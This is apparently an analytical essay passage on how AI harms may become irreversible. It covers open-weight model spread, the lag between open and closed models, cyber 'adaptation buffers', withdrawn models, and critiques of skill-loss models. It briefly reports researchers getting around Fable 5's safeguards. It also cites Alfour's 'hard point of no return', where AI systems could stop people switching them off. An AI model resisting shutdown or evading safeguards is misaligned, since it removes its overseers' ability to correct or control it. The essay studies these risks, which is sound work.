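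| | Amount in use, yearly change | Harm per unit, yearly change | Total harm after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 after emissions stop | −1.9% | 0 | 91% |
| Model that people abandon | −20% | 0 | 33% |
| Model that spreads while defences improve | +10% | −30% | 27% |
| Model that some people abandon and others adapt | −20% | +40% | 176% |

*Total harm as a share of the starting level.*

Harm from a model can therefore fall faster than harm from CFCs even if nobody deletes a copy, or rise even as people lose interest. Harm from image models is being pushed in both directions. One defence is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires websites in the United States to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law doesn't remove the models, but it shortens the time that each image circulates.

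Unlike a molecule of CFC-11, an old model can become more dangerous to ordinary people after its release, as methods of adapting it improve. Hawkins and colleagues found that people could adapt a model to depict a specific person with as few as 20 photographs, which made celebrities the easiest targets. A year later, Cui and colleagues found that some methods needed only one. Of the 24,105 fake sexual images and videos they identified over 41 days in early 2026, 56% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with about 5% in earlier studies. Some of this difference arises because an earlier study looked at a marketplace that allowed only celebrities.

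Better models also draw users away from old ones. This reduces the harm done with the old model, but not necessarily the total harm. Flux, a newer open-weight image model from Black Forest Labs, came out in August 2024, the same month that Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5. By the end of the year, Hawkins and colleagues could find 1,271 Flux variants that imitated real people, compared with 810 for the whole Stable Diffusion family. Someone tracking only the withdrawn model might have seen its use decline and concluded that the problem was fading.

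### How much a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues accept that publishing weights "is irreversible", but they think the debate should focus on marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. If a criminal can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk, however many copies exist. The researchers surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk.

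*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risks of open models. An analyst specifies the threat, then examines the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The method is useful because it exposes arguments that skip a step. For instance, a test in which a model gives dangerous advice shows little about added risk unless somebody checks what a search engine would have given.

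Irreversibility and marginal risk are compatible concepts, because irreversibility concerns the number of copies and marginal risk concerns the harm per use. But Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as models and defences improve, so an assessment made on the day of release describes only the risk on that day. Because the copies remain for years, a developer would need to estimate the risk over that whole period, including what users will learn to do with the model.

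The choice of baseline can also hide a large change. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a kind of abuse 10% more harmful than the last. Each release would look minor compared with its predecessor, but together they would make the abuse about 2.6 times as harmful. Flux may have added harm even though an alternative, Stable Diffusion, was already widely available. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in the month Flux appeared and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because methods for making variants were also becoming cheaper.

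In 2023 the US president ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. They call open release "one-directional" because a company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but cannot close a model it has already published. They recommend that developers of open models set stricter limits before release, since most of the usual controls will be unavailable afterwards. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

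They disagree with Barnett about the most extreme dangers. Their framework does not cover the risk of people losing control of an AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Barnett thinks that a model that could automate AI research, or be modified to do so, would be almost impossible to contain once its weights were public. Evidence from today's models can't settle the disagreement, because Barnett is worried about a model that may not exist yet, and the first clear evidence might come from a release that nobody could reverse.

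The difference between open and closed release matters most when a model can do something that no available model can. Waiting then has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. A six-month delay for outside testing gives up six months of benefits, while the harm from a mistaken release could be much greater and last much longer. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, the delay gives up the same benefits but protects almost nobody. Even for a new ability, waiting helps only until another developer publishes a model that has it.

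## The spread of AI capabilities from leading developers to everyone else

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose its lead, because other developers can train their own models to do the same things. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first AI developer to reach it to many others. One route is copying published weights, which nobody can take back. Four other routes don't require copying weights, so abilities might keep spreading even if the leading developers stopped training today.

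### Four routes that need no copied weights

AI capabilities can spread from leading developers to everyone else without theft. A developer may publish its methods, computing hardware may get cheaper, other researchers may find more efficient ways to train models, and a competitor may study a model's outputs until it can reproduce the model's abilities.

Published research lets a follower skip the failed experiments that led to a method, but the follower still needs skill to use the method. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article about a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, attributes the company's success mainly to being very good at its work after years on the same line of models.

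Cheaper computing lets more people afford a given training run, though the run still takes the same number of operations. More efficient training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability.

A developer can send many questions to a rival's hosted model and train its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. The rival can stop further collection by cutting off access, but answers already collected stay useful.

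It is hard to say how much each route contributes. If a follower matches a leader with far less computing power, it may have found a better method or learned from the leader's outputs.

### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure diffusion by how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. This delay covers the time another developer needs to build an equivalent model and decide to publish it. It ends when the first developer does so, so most developers are further behind than it suggests.

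In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available, found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the time since then as the delay. This rule treats an open model as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower, as long as the difference is not statistically significant. If open models had to score strictly higher than the closed model, the average would be six months.

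Epoch gives two reasons why the true delay may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, so those models have no score. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. According to the post, some of the difference may arise because outside companies host open models badly.

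*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer, slightly lower figure. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The delay grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a figure taken just after a release is lower than one taken just before the next. Epoch's daily average avoids this problem. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the short delay depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish.

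In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models that AISI tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

The range of four to seven months comes largely from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer such networks, and they lack the active defenders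 that real companies may have.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to the four-month-older model on cyber tasks, but judged its overall abilities similar to those of a model from December 2025, six months older than GLM-5.2. A single estimate of the delay for AI as a whole can therefore be wrong by months for a particular ability.

In October 2026, Epoch estimated the delay on cyber tasks at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This looks longer than AISI's estimate because Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counted from each model's release. Counted from the August release of GLM-5.3, the best open model, the delay would be about five months, well within AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar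 figure of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research.

### From a data centre to a home computer

People can download an open model long before most of them can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which estimated that open models trail the leading ones by about 4.4 months. That estimate is for models running on hosted servers. On the report's quality index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, one of the largest open models.

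The usual estimate of how quickly AI capabilities reach consumer graphics cards was published by Epoch in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises it as a year or less for a model that fits on such a card to match the performance of the most capable models of the day. The estimate is more than a year old, and the largest models have grown since. It covers only running a model, not training one.

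Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 15 months. Two fitted lines are weak evidence for that projection, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Raschka's December figures do not suggest that the gap is about to close, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days at release was only slightly better than the 71 days of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024.

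### If the largest training runs stopped

All these delays come from a period when the leading developers kept training larger models. To find out how much spread is already committed, we need to suppose they stop, and the answer depends on what else stops, as it does for committed warming.

Suppose first that governments end the largest training runs but research on efficiency continues. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, the time until a developer can reach the same level with 1/R of the computing is

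t = ln R / ln g

Epoch's table of models gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with a five-hundredth as many operations (10²⁴) could train an equally capable model after about 5.7 years (ln 500 / ln 3).

Nobody knows g precisely. Barnett cites estimates by Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025) that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Two comparisons from Epoch's table show how estimates can differ this much. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the computing and scored clearly higher, which implies an improvement of at least 2.8-fold a year. Gemma 2 9B came out about a year after a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and scored only slightly lower with about 1/49 of the computing, which implies an improvement of more than 40-fold a year.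 Small models like Gemma may learn from the outputs of larger ones, and the computing used to produce those outputs is not included in the small models' totals.

The size of a reduction in computing depends as much on how much the first model used as on how fast efficiency improves. Less than seven months after Grok 4, the open model Kimi K2.5 reached a similar score with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 as many. Grok 4 had probably used much more computing than its score required, because efficiency did not improve 86-fold in that time. Most of the 500-fold reduction was therefore possible almost at once.

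| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations | Years from 5.8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 0.4 |

A forecast that starts from the largest training run can therefore be several years too long. But researchers measured these rates while the leaders were still training new models, which gave followers new methods to copy and better outputs to learn from. Efficiency might improve more slowly without those new models.

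If efficiency research stops too, developers can become more efficient only by adopting better methods that others already know. Computing would keep getting cheaper, but that alone would probably lower costs much more slowly. If a fixed budget bought 1.3 times as many operations each year, a 500-fold reduction in cost would take about 24 years.

| What stops | What continues | Further spread |
|---|---|---|
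| The largest training runs | Efficiency research, cheaper computing, distillation | A 500-fold reduction in the computing needed within about 1.5 to 5.7 years, or sooner if the first model was wasteful |
| Efficiency research as well | Adoption of known methods, cheaper computing, distillation | Quick spread to developers who can afford the best known methods, then much slower |
| Growth in computing and access to leading hosted models as well | Adoption of known methods, use of collected outputs, copying of published weights | Limited to what people can do with existing methods, chips, outputs and weights |

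Committed warming helps frame the question of how AI capabilities spread, but it is a poor guide to the answer. Land and ocean keep removing carbon dioxide after emissions stop, whereas developers lose knowledge only when companies close or skilled people retire. Efficiency research is also a choice, like building another coal plant, so the years in the table assume that people will continue it. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some of this research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

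A limit on the size of training runs would not keep the frontier at its current level. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, and training efficiency improved 3-fold a year, developers under the limit would reach Grok 4's level within about 3.6 years and then pass it.

### Improving a model that already exists

Developers can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training, the initial run on a huge collection of text. For example, GLM-5.3 appeared about two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the initial stage.

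Some of the gains were large. On a set of difficult hacking tasks run by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% and GLM-5.2 on none, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Post-training on this scale still takes computing power and skilled staff, and Z.ai has plenty of both. But GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another well-equipped group could have tried similar post-training without Z.ai's permission.

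Users can get more from a model without further training by letting it work for longer. Lyptus measured the length of hacking tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a human would need. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of two million. A ban on large training runs would not prevent either kind of improvement. The committed spread therefore includes abilities that existing models have not yet shown and that tests on the day of release can miss.

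### The adaptation buffer

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. People can use that time to prepare for an ability whose spread they may not be able to stop. AISI similarly describes its four to seven months as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models.

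In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Their head start was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic said that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived", less than five months after its own announcement.

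Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account needs checking against other evidence. On one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch's broader index of cyber ability shows a clearer gap, with GLM-5.3 at 160, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. By the end of August, the buffer had probably ended for some hacking tasks, but perhaps not for everything Mythos Preview could do.

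It is also uncertain when a buffer starts. A developer may have a capability for months before announcing it, and Raschka starts counting only when a closed model becomes publicly available, so a release limited to selected defenders does not start his count. For a hospital's IT department, the buffer that matters starts when the hospital, or someone who writes its software, can use the new capability for defence.

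Five months is long enough to find many vulnerabilities, but each one stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Suppose defenders find 10,000 vulnerabilities at the start of a five-month buffer, and the number still open halves every two and a half months. When the buffer ends, 2,500 are still open.

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the weakness was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. For those vulnerabilities, the delay that matters is the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Software companies could gain a lot by shortening that delay, and they can do so whether or not anyone slows the spread of models.

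### Whether society has a critical speed

The buffer resembles tipping that happens because a change is too fast. Here the change would be the growth in attackers' capabilities, and the system that fails to keep up would be the defenders.

An invented example shows what it would take for this to be tipping. Suppose that defenders can fix 1,000 vulnerabilities a month. They keep up if attackers learn to exploit 900 new ones a month, but at 1,100 the backlog grows by 100 a month. So far this is only a delay, because the backlog would shrink again if the rate of new exploits fell back to 900.

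Now suppose that successful attacks keep defenders busy with repairs, so that for every ten vulnerabilities in the backlog, they can fix one fewer a month. With 1,100 new vulnerabilities a month, the backlog B grows by 100 + 0.1B a month and passes 1,000 after about seven months. After that, returning to 900 new vulnerabilities a month doesn't shrink the backlog, because defenders can fix fewer than 900. It keeps growing until somebody hires more defenders or cuts the number of new vulnerabilities further.

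A critical speed for society would depend on quantities like these, including how fast defenders can work and how much attacks slow them down. AISI and Epoch measure how quickly abilities spread, but neither estimates how quickly society can adapt or how fast abilities would have to spread for it to fail. Ament and colleagues came closer by measuring a case in which attackers could move faster than updates, but only for one browser. Their result shows that defenders can be too slow in a particular case, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to recover.

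## Reliance on AI: withdrawn models and lost human skills

A developer can switch off a hosted model without finding every copy, but somebody has to be willing to do it, and people who rely on the model may resist. In a 2025 essay on LessWrong, Gabriel Alfour distinguishes two points of no return: a hard one, when AI systems are capable enough to stop people from turning them off, and a soft one, when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic lives depend on AI. Alfour thinks the soft point is about as difficult to recover from as the hard one, and is likely to come first.

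Alfour's essay places the soft point at the time when people could still turn the systems off in theory but no longer have enough political will to do it. A commenter objected that political will fluctuates, so a lack of it today doesn't mean there is no way back. Voters who lost their jobs to AI, for instance, might elect a government that opposed it. Alfour called this "a failure of my writing" and said he meant a time when AI interests have captured so much of society that no independent will to govern is left.

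The correction makes the soft point a real point of no return, but it also makes that point much harder to recognise. An opinion poll can show that voters don't want to restrict AI this year, but showing that they could never come to want it would require evidence that elections, courts and newspapers no longer work independently.

People can also rely on an AI in a more practical way, when they would like to stop using it but can no longer do the work without it. Withdrawn models provide some evidence about whether people are willing to stop, and studies of skill loss provide some evidence about whether they are able to.

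### GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in early August 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that users got no warning and lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Many people were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post whose author said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users had it again.

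OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some of them remained very attached to it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) describes their attempts to make a replacement.

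The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have liked to keep the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. The retirement was also only partial, because developers can still use the model through OpenAI's API, a service that lets other software send requests to it, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Companies that had built products on GPT-4o could keep using it, so the retirement mostly affected people who used the model for conversation.

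The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was more abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Pygas (2026) reports in *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* that Anthropic complied but disputed the need for a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

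The government's concern was security. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It still added a filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Fortune (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

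Fable 5 was more restricted when it came back. When the new filter blocked a request, as it did with some harmless coding tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind repeated its coding tests and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that result, and it may reflect how often the filter intervened more than how well Fable 5 itself performs.

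Both cases show that the hard point had not arrived for these models, because their developers could switch them off. The cases are weaker evidence about the soft point. OpenAI gave way to its users in August 2025, but six months later it could retire the model with two weeks' notice. Fable 5 was so new that few businesses can have depended on it. In both cases, people who lost one model could use another from the same company. A stronger test would be to withdraw every comparable model at once, after businesses had reorganised their work around them.

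### What the studies of skill loss measured

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a small camera. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that this share fell by 21% in relative terms when the doctors worked without AI after 12 weeks of using it. A doctor who had found adenomas in 30% of patients would now find them in about 24%. This is a serious loss if AI caused it, but other changes over time, such as a different mix of patients, could also have contributed, and 19 doctors is a small group.

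In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, school students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers and did no worse than the controls, so the effect depended on how the students used AI.

Park and colleagues treat both results as forgetting, but the students may have learned less to begin with. A student who copies answers for four sessions never acquires the skill. Practice may be the remedy in either case, but the experiment provides little evidence about how fast people lose skills they already have.

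For each study, Park and colleagues calculate a forgetting rate

β = −ln(1 − decline)/t

where t is the length of exposure. The colonoscopy result gives −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. If the decline continued at this rate, doctors who used AI for a year would find only about 36% as many adenomas without it as they had before. The study cannot show whether this would happen, because one measurement after 12 weeks is equally compatible with a small early drop that then stops.

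Two other calibrations are weaker. In one, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness after long use of autopilots, and Park and colleagues count this as a 38% loss of capability. This assumes that nearly all the pilots would have passed before, and that the share who fail measures how much skill the average pilot has lost. In the other, they call a correlation of −0.68 between using satellite navigation and spatial memory consistent with a 30% decline, but a correlation measures how closely two things vary together and can't by itself give the size of a decline.

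All four estimates rest on a decline measured at a single time, so they cannot show whether the skill returns. Researchers would have to take the AI away and test the same people repeatedly over the following months to find out. Park and colleagues call for long-term studies of recovery because their model differs most from simpler ones on recovery.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model of Park and colleagues consists of two equations:

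dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. In the first equation, people learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, at a rate that depends on α. They learn faster once they have some skill to build on, then more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The last term is forgetting, which grows with delegation.

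In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K is greater than H) and less when it is worse. They also delegate more when others do, and the δ term represents this social pressure.

Suppose people start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks to an AI with a capability of 0.9. In the main simulations, α is 0.05, β is 0.03, and γ and δ are both 0.5. With these values, skill rises at first by about 0.005 per time step and delegation by 0.009. If skill is still 0.8 when people delegate half their tasks, skill falls by about 0.008 per step. The AI's advantage then grows, which leads people to delegate more and lose skill faster.

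If K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable and only the dependent state remains stable.

The claimed threshold of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, repeated 50 times for each value of K. Average skill at the end was above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues define the threshold as the value of K at which skill falls most steeply. This threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other parameters.

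This result differs from that of the two equations alone, which put the loss of the skilled state at K = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to chance fluctuations that push simulated people across the boundary between the two states, which is tipping by noise. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. When the researchers instead solved the equations for people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2%, skill stayed near 1 for every K below 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on the population as well as the AI. The simulations also include a parameter for the AI's scope (the range of tasks it can do) that appears in neither equation.

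To compare real models with the threshold, Park and colleagues divide the models' scores on four professional tests by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, gets 0.96. By this measure AI passed the threshold in 2023, and at K = 0.95 the simulation leaves people with less than 5% of full skill. Professionals plainly haven't lost that much. The collapse could still be ahead, because the simulation's time steps have no fixed length, so this doesn't refute the model. But it does mean the threshold is little use as a warning. Park and colleagues also say that test scores may overstate what AI can do in real work.

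### The fit to school test scores

The paper's main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 scores from 15 countries and explained 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. An exponential decline explained 96.1% but needed 16 parameters, so their model did better after a standard statistical penalty for extra parameters.

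The comparison may be less impressive than it looks. Fifteen of the exponential model's parameters are starting levels, one for each country. Three shared parameters can't explain why Indonesia scores so far below Sweden, so the researchers' model presumably also starts each country at its own level. If it takes those levels from the data, they serve the same purpose as the exponential model's 15 parameters but aren't counted as parameters. Much of the 94.6% could then arise because countries with high scores tend to keep them.

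More importantly, the fit tests only the first equation. For D, the researchers used the share of each country's population that was online, which is a poor measure of how much mathematics students delegate to AI. Because they took D from data, the fit did not use the second equation, which describes how people decide to delegate. Without that equation, there is no feedback between skill and delegation, so the fit does not test the threshold.

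The fitted values also imply that if 90% of a country stayed online, its students would eventually lose nearly all their mathematical ability, even without AI. The loss would take centuries, so the data can't rule it out, but few people would believe it.

Park and colleagues accept that the PISA data cannot establish a cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. They are less careful in the abstract, where they say that the model "identifies a critical threshold" and describe the model as validated.

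### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues also claim that dependence is practically irreversible. They put the recovery time at roughly 1/(αε), which is 100/α when ε is 0.01. If α is 0.05, regaining half of full skill takes about 2,000 time steps. They conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating, D is zero and the first equation becomes

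dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time to go from no skill to half of full skill is then

t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01 this is about 4.6/α, or 92 steps. The estimate of 2,000 does not account for the fact that, although the first steps are very slow, each gain makes the next one quicker. Similarly, someone who knows a hundred words of a language can learn the next hundred from a simple book.

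| ε, the ability to learn from nothing | Steps to half of full skill, from the equation | Steps according to 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |

*Assuming α = 0.05, no skill at the start and no delegation.*

A sensitivity analysis elsewhere in the paper agrees with the shorter time. It gives 77.8 steps for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25, almost exactly what the equation gives if people start with 1% of full skill. With the simulation's rates, people who delegate everything take about 154 steps to fall from full skill to 1%, then need 78 steps of practice to get back to half of full skill and 121 to reach 90%. This contradicts the paper's claim that recovery is "orders of magnitude slower" than the loss.

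The claim about centuries fails as well. If each step is a month, ten years of complete delegation reduce skill to about 3%, and five and a half years of practice restore it to half. The fit to PISA data gives slower learning. If its rates are yearly, recovering from zero to half would take about 350 years, but forgetting is also slower, so a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of people's skill.

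These calculations assume that people stop delegating, but under the second equation they may not. Both of its terms contain D(1 − D), so if D is exactly 1, it stays at 1 even if the AI disappears and K falls to zero. If D is slightly below 1 and both K and people's skill are zero, the first term is zero but social pressure still increases D, so in the model people delegate more and more of their work to an AI that no longer exists.

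This produces the model's irreversibility, which is an artefact. If a hospital's AI stops working, its doctors can't keep delegating to it, so they have to do the work themselves, perhaps badly, or leave it undone. Park and colleagues recognise this in their simulations of temporary AI failures, where they set D to zero for as long as a failure lasts. When K was 0.9, failures in 25% of time steps raised average skill from 0.127 to 0.346 because they forced people to practise.

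The same simulations suggest that practice helps. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, their skill was 92% higher than the baseline, but still less than a third of full competence (0.305, compared with 0.159 at baseline). To stay just above half, they had to do 40% of tasks without AI.

A slow recovery can be disastrous even if the loss is reversible. If a step is a week, the 92 steps in the table are 21 months, and a hospital that loses its AI needs competent doctors by the next day. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, written instructions and apprenticeships, which would keep something to learn from and so raise ε. In the table, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.10 halves the recovery time. The recommendation holds despite the error in the estimate, because it requires only that practice and teaching speed up recovery.

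### Skill loss in a model of financial markets

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use skill loss to explain how markets might get stuck with AI. In their model, fund managers choose between AI and their own judgement. AI systems tend to make the same mistakes because they share data and designs. Managers risk dismissal if they depart from what others do and then perform worse, so each has a reason to use AI if most others do. As this career pressure rises, the market can jump from a mixture of methods to almost universal use of AI.

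While managers rely on AI, their own judgement gets worse. Career pressure then has to fall below the level that caused the jump to AI before they will go back to their own judgement, an effect called hysteresis. Meng and Chen present a theorem that this cannot happen in their type of model unless something such as skill loss accumulates over time. Under the theorem, a market without such accumulation returns at the same pressure at which it jumped.

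The theorem is hard to reconcile with another of their results, which is that over a range of career pressure the market has two stable levels of AI use, one low and one high, and the low level disappears when pressure passes a critical value. Suppose that pressure rises just past this value and then falls just below it. Both levels are stable again, but nearly everybody is using AI, and no manager wants to be the first to stop. The market should therefore stay at the high level even if nobody has lost any skill. The fold equation for climate tipping has hysteresis for the same reason. For the theorem to hold, something would have to make the managers all switch back together. Otherwise, the market can get stuck at the high level without any skill loss, though skill loss makes it harder to return to the low one.

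Meng and Chen also describe recovery as inherently slower than loss, although the equation from which they derive skill loss doesn't require this. In simplified notation it is

J(next period) = (1 − f)J + e(1 − d)

where J is the precision of a manager's judgement, f is the fraction that fades each period, e is the experience gained by working without AI, and d is the degree of reliance on AI. Suppose f is 5%. A manager who relies completely on AI loses half of J in about 14 periods. If the manager then stops using AI, the gap between J and its full value also shrinks by 5% a period, so half the loss is made up in another 14 periods.

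The main model uses an approximation that leaves out the gain from new experience. Judgement can get worse or stay the same but never improve, so the approximation assumes permanent skill loss instead of explaining it. With the fuller equation, managers who practised would recover, and any hysteresis due to skill loss alone would be a delay that fades.

Meng and Chen test other parts of their theory on 99.5 million investment holdings reported by US fund managers. The average similarity between managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This fits the claim that managers are converging, but the holdings data cannot show whether managers have become worse at judging investments for themselves.

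### Boundaries that move

The Silicon Boundaries project applies the idea of thresholds to society. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, at the University of Oxford, and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs launched it on 26 March 2026. It covers nine areas, including mental health, democratic stability and financial markets, and takes its name from planetary boundaries, a framework of environmental limits. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) defines a silicon boundary as a threshold where AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits, and says that crossing one could trigger irreversible tipping points.

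Whether AI does more harm than good is a separate question from whether the harm is irreversible. AI could do more harm than good in schools for several years, and schools could then change how they use it. The harm would become irreversible only if something else happened, such as teachers losing the skills to work without AI and nobody being left to train new ones. The announcement says that the boundaries often reinforce one another, but it gives no evidence that any harm would continue after people cut back on AI.

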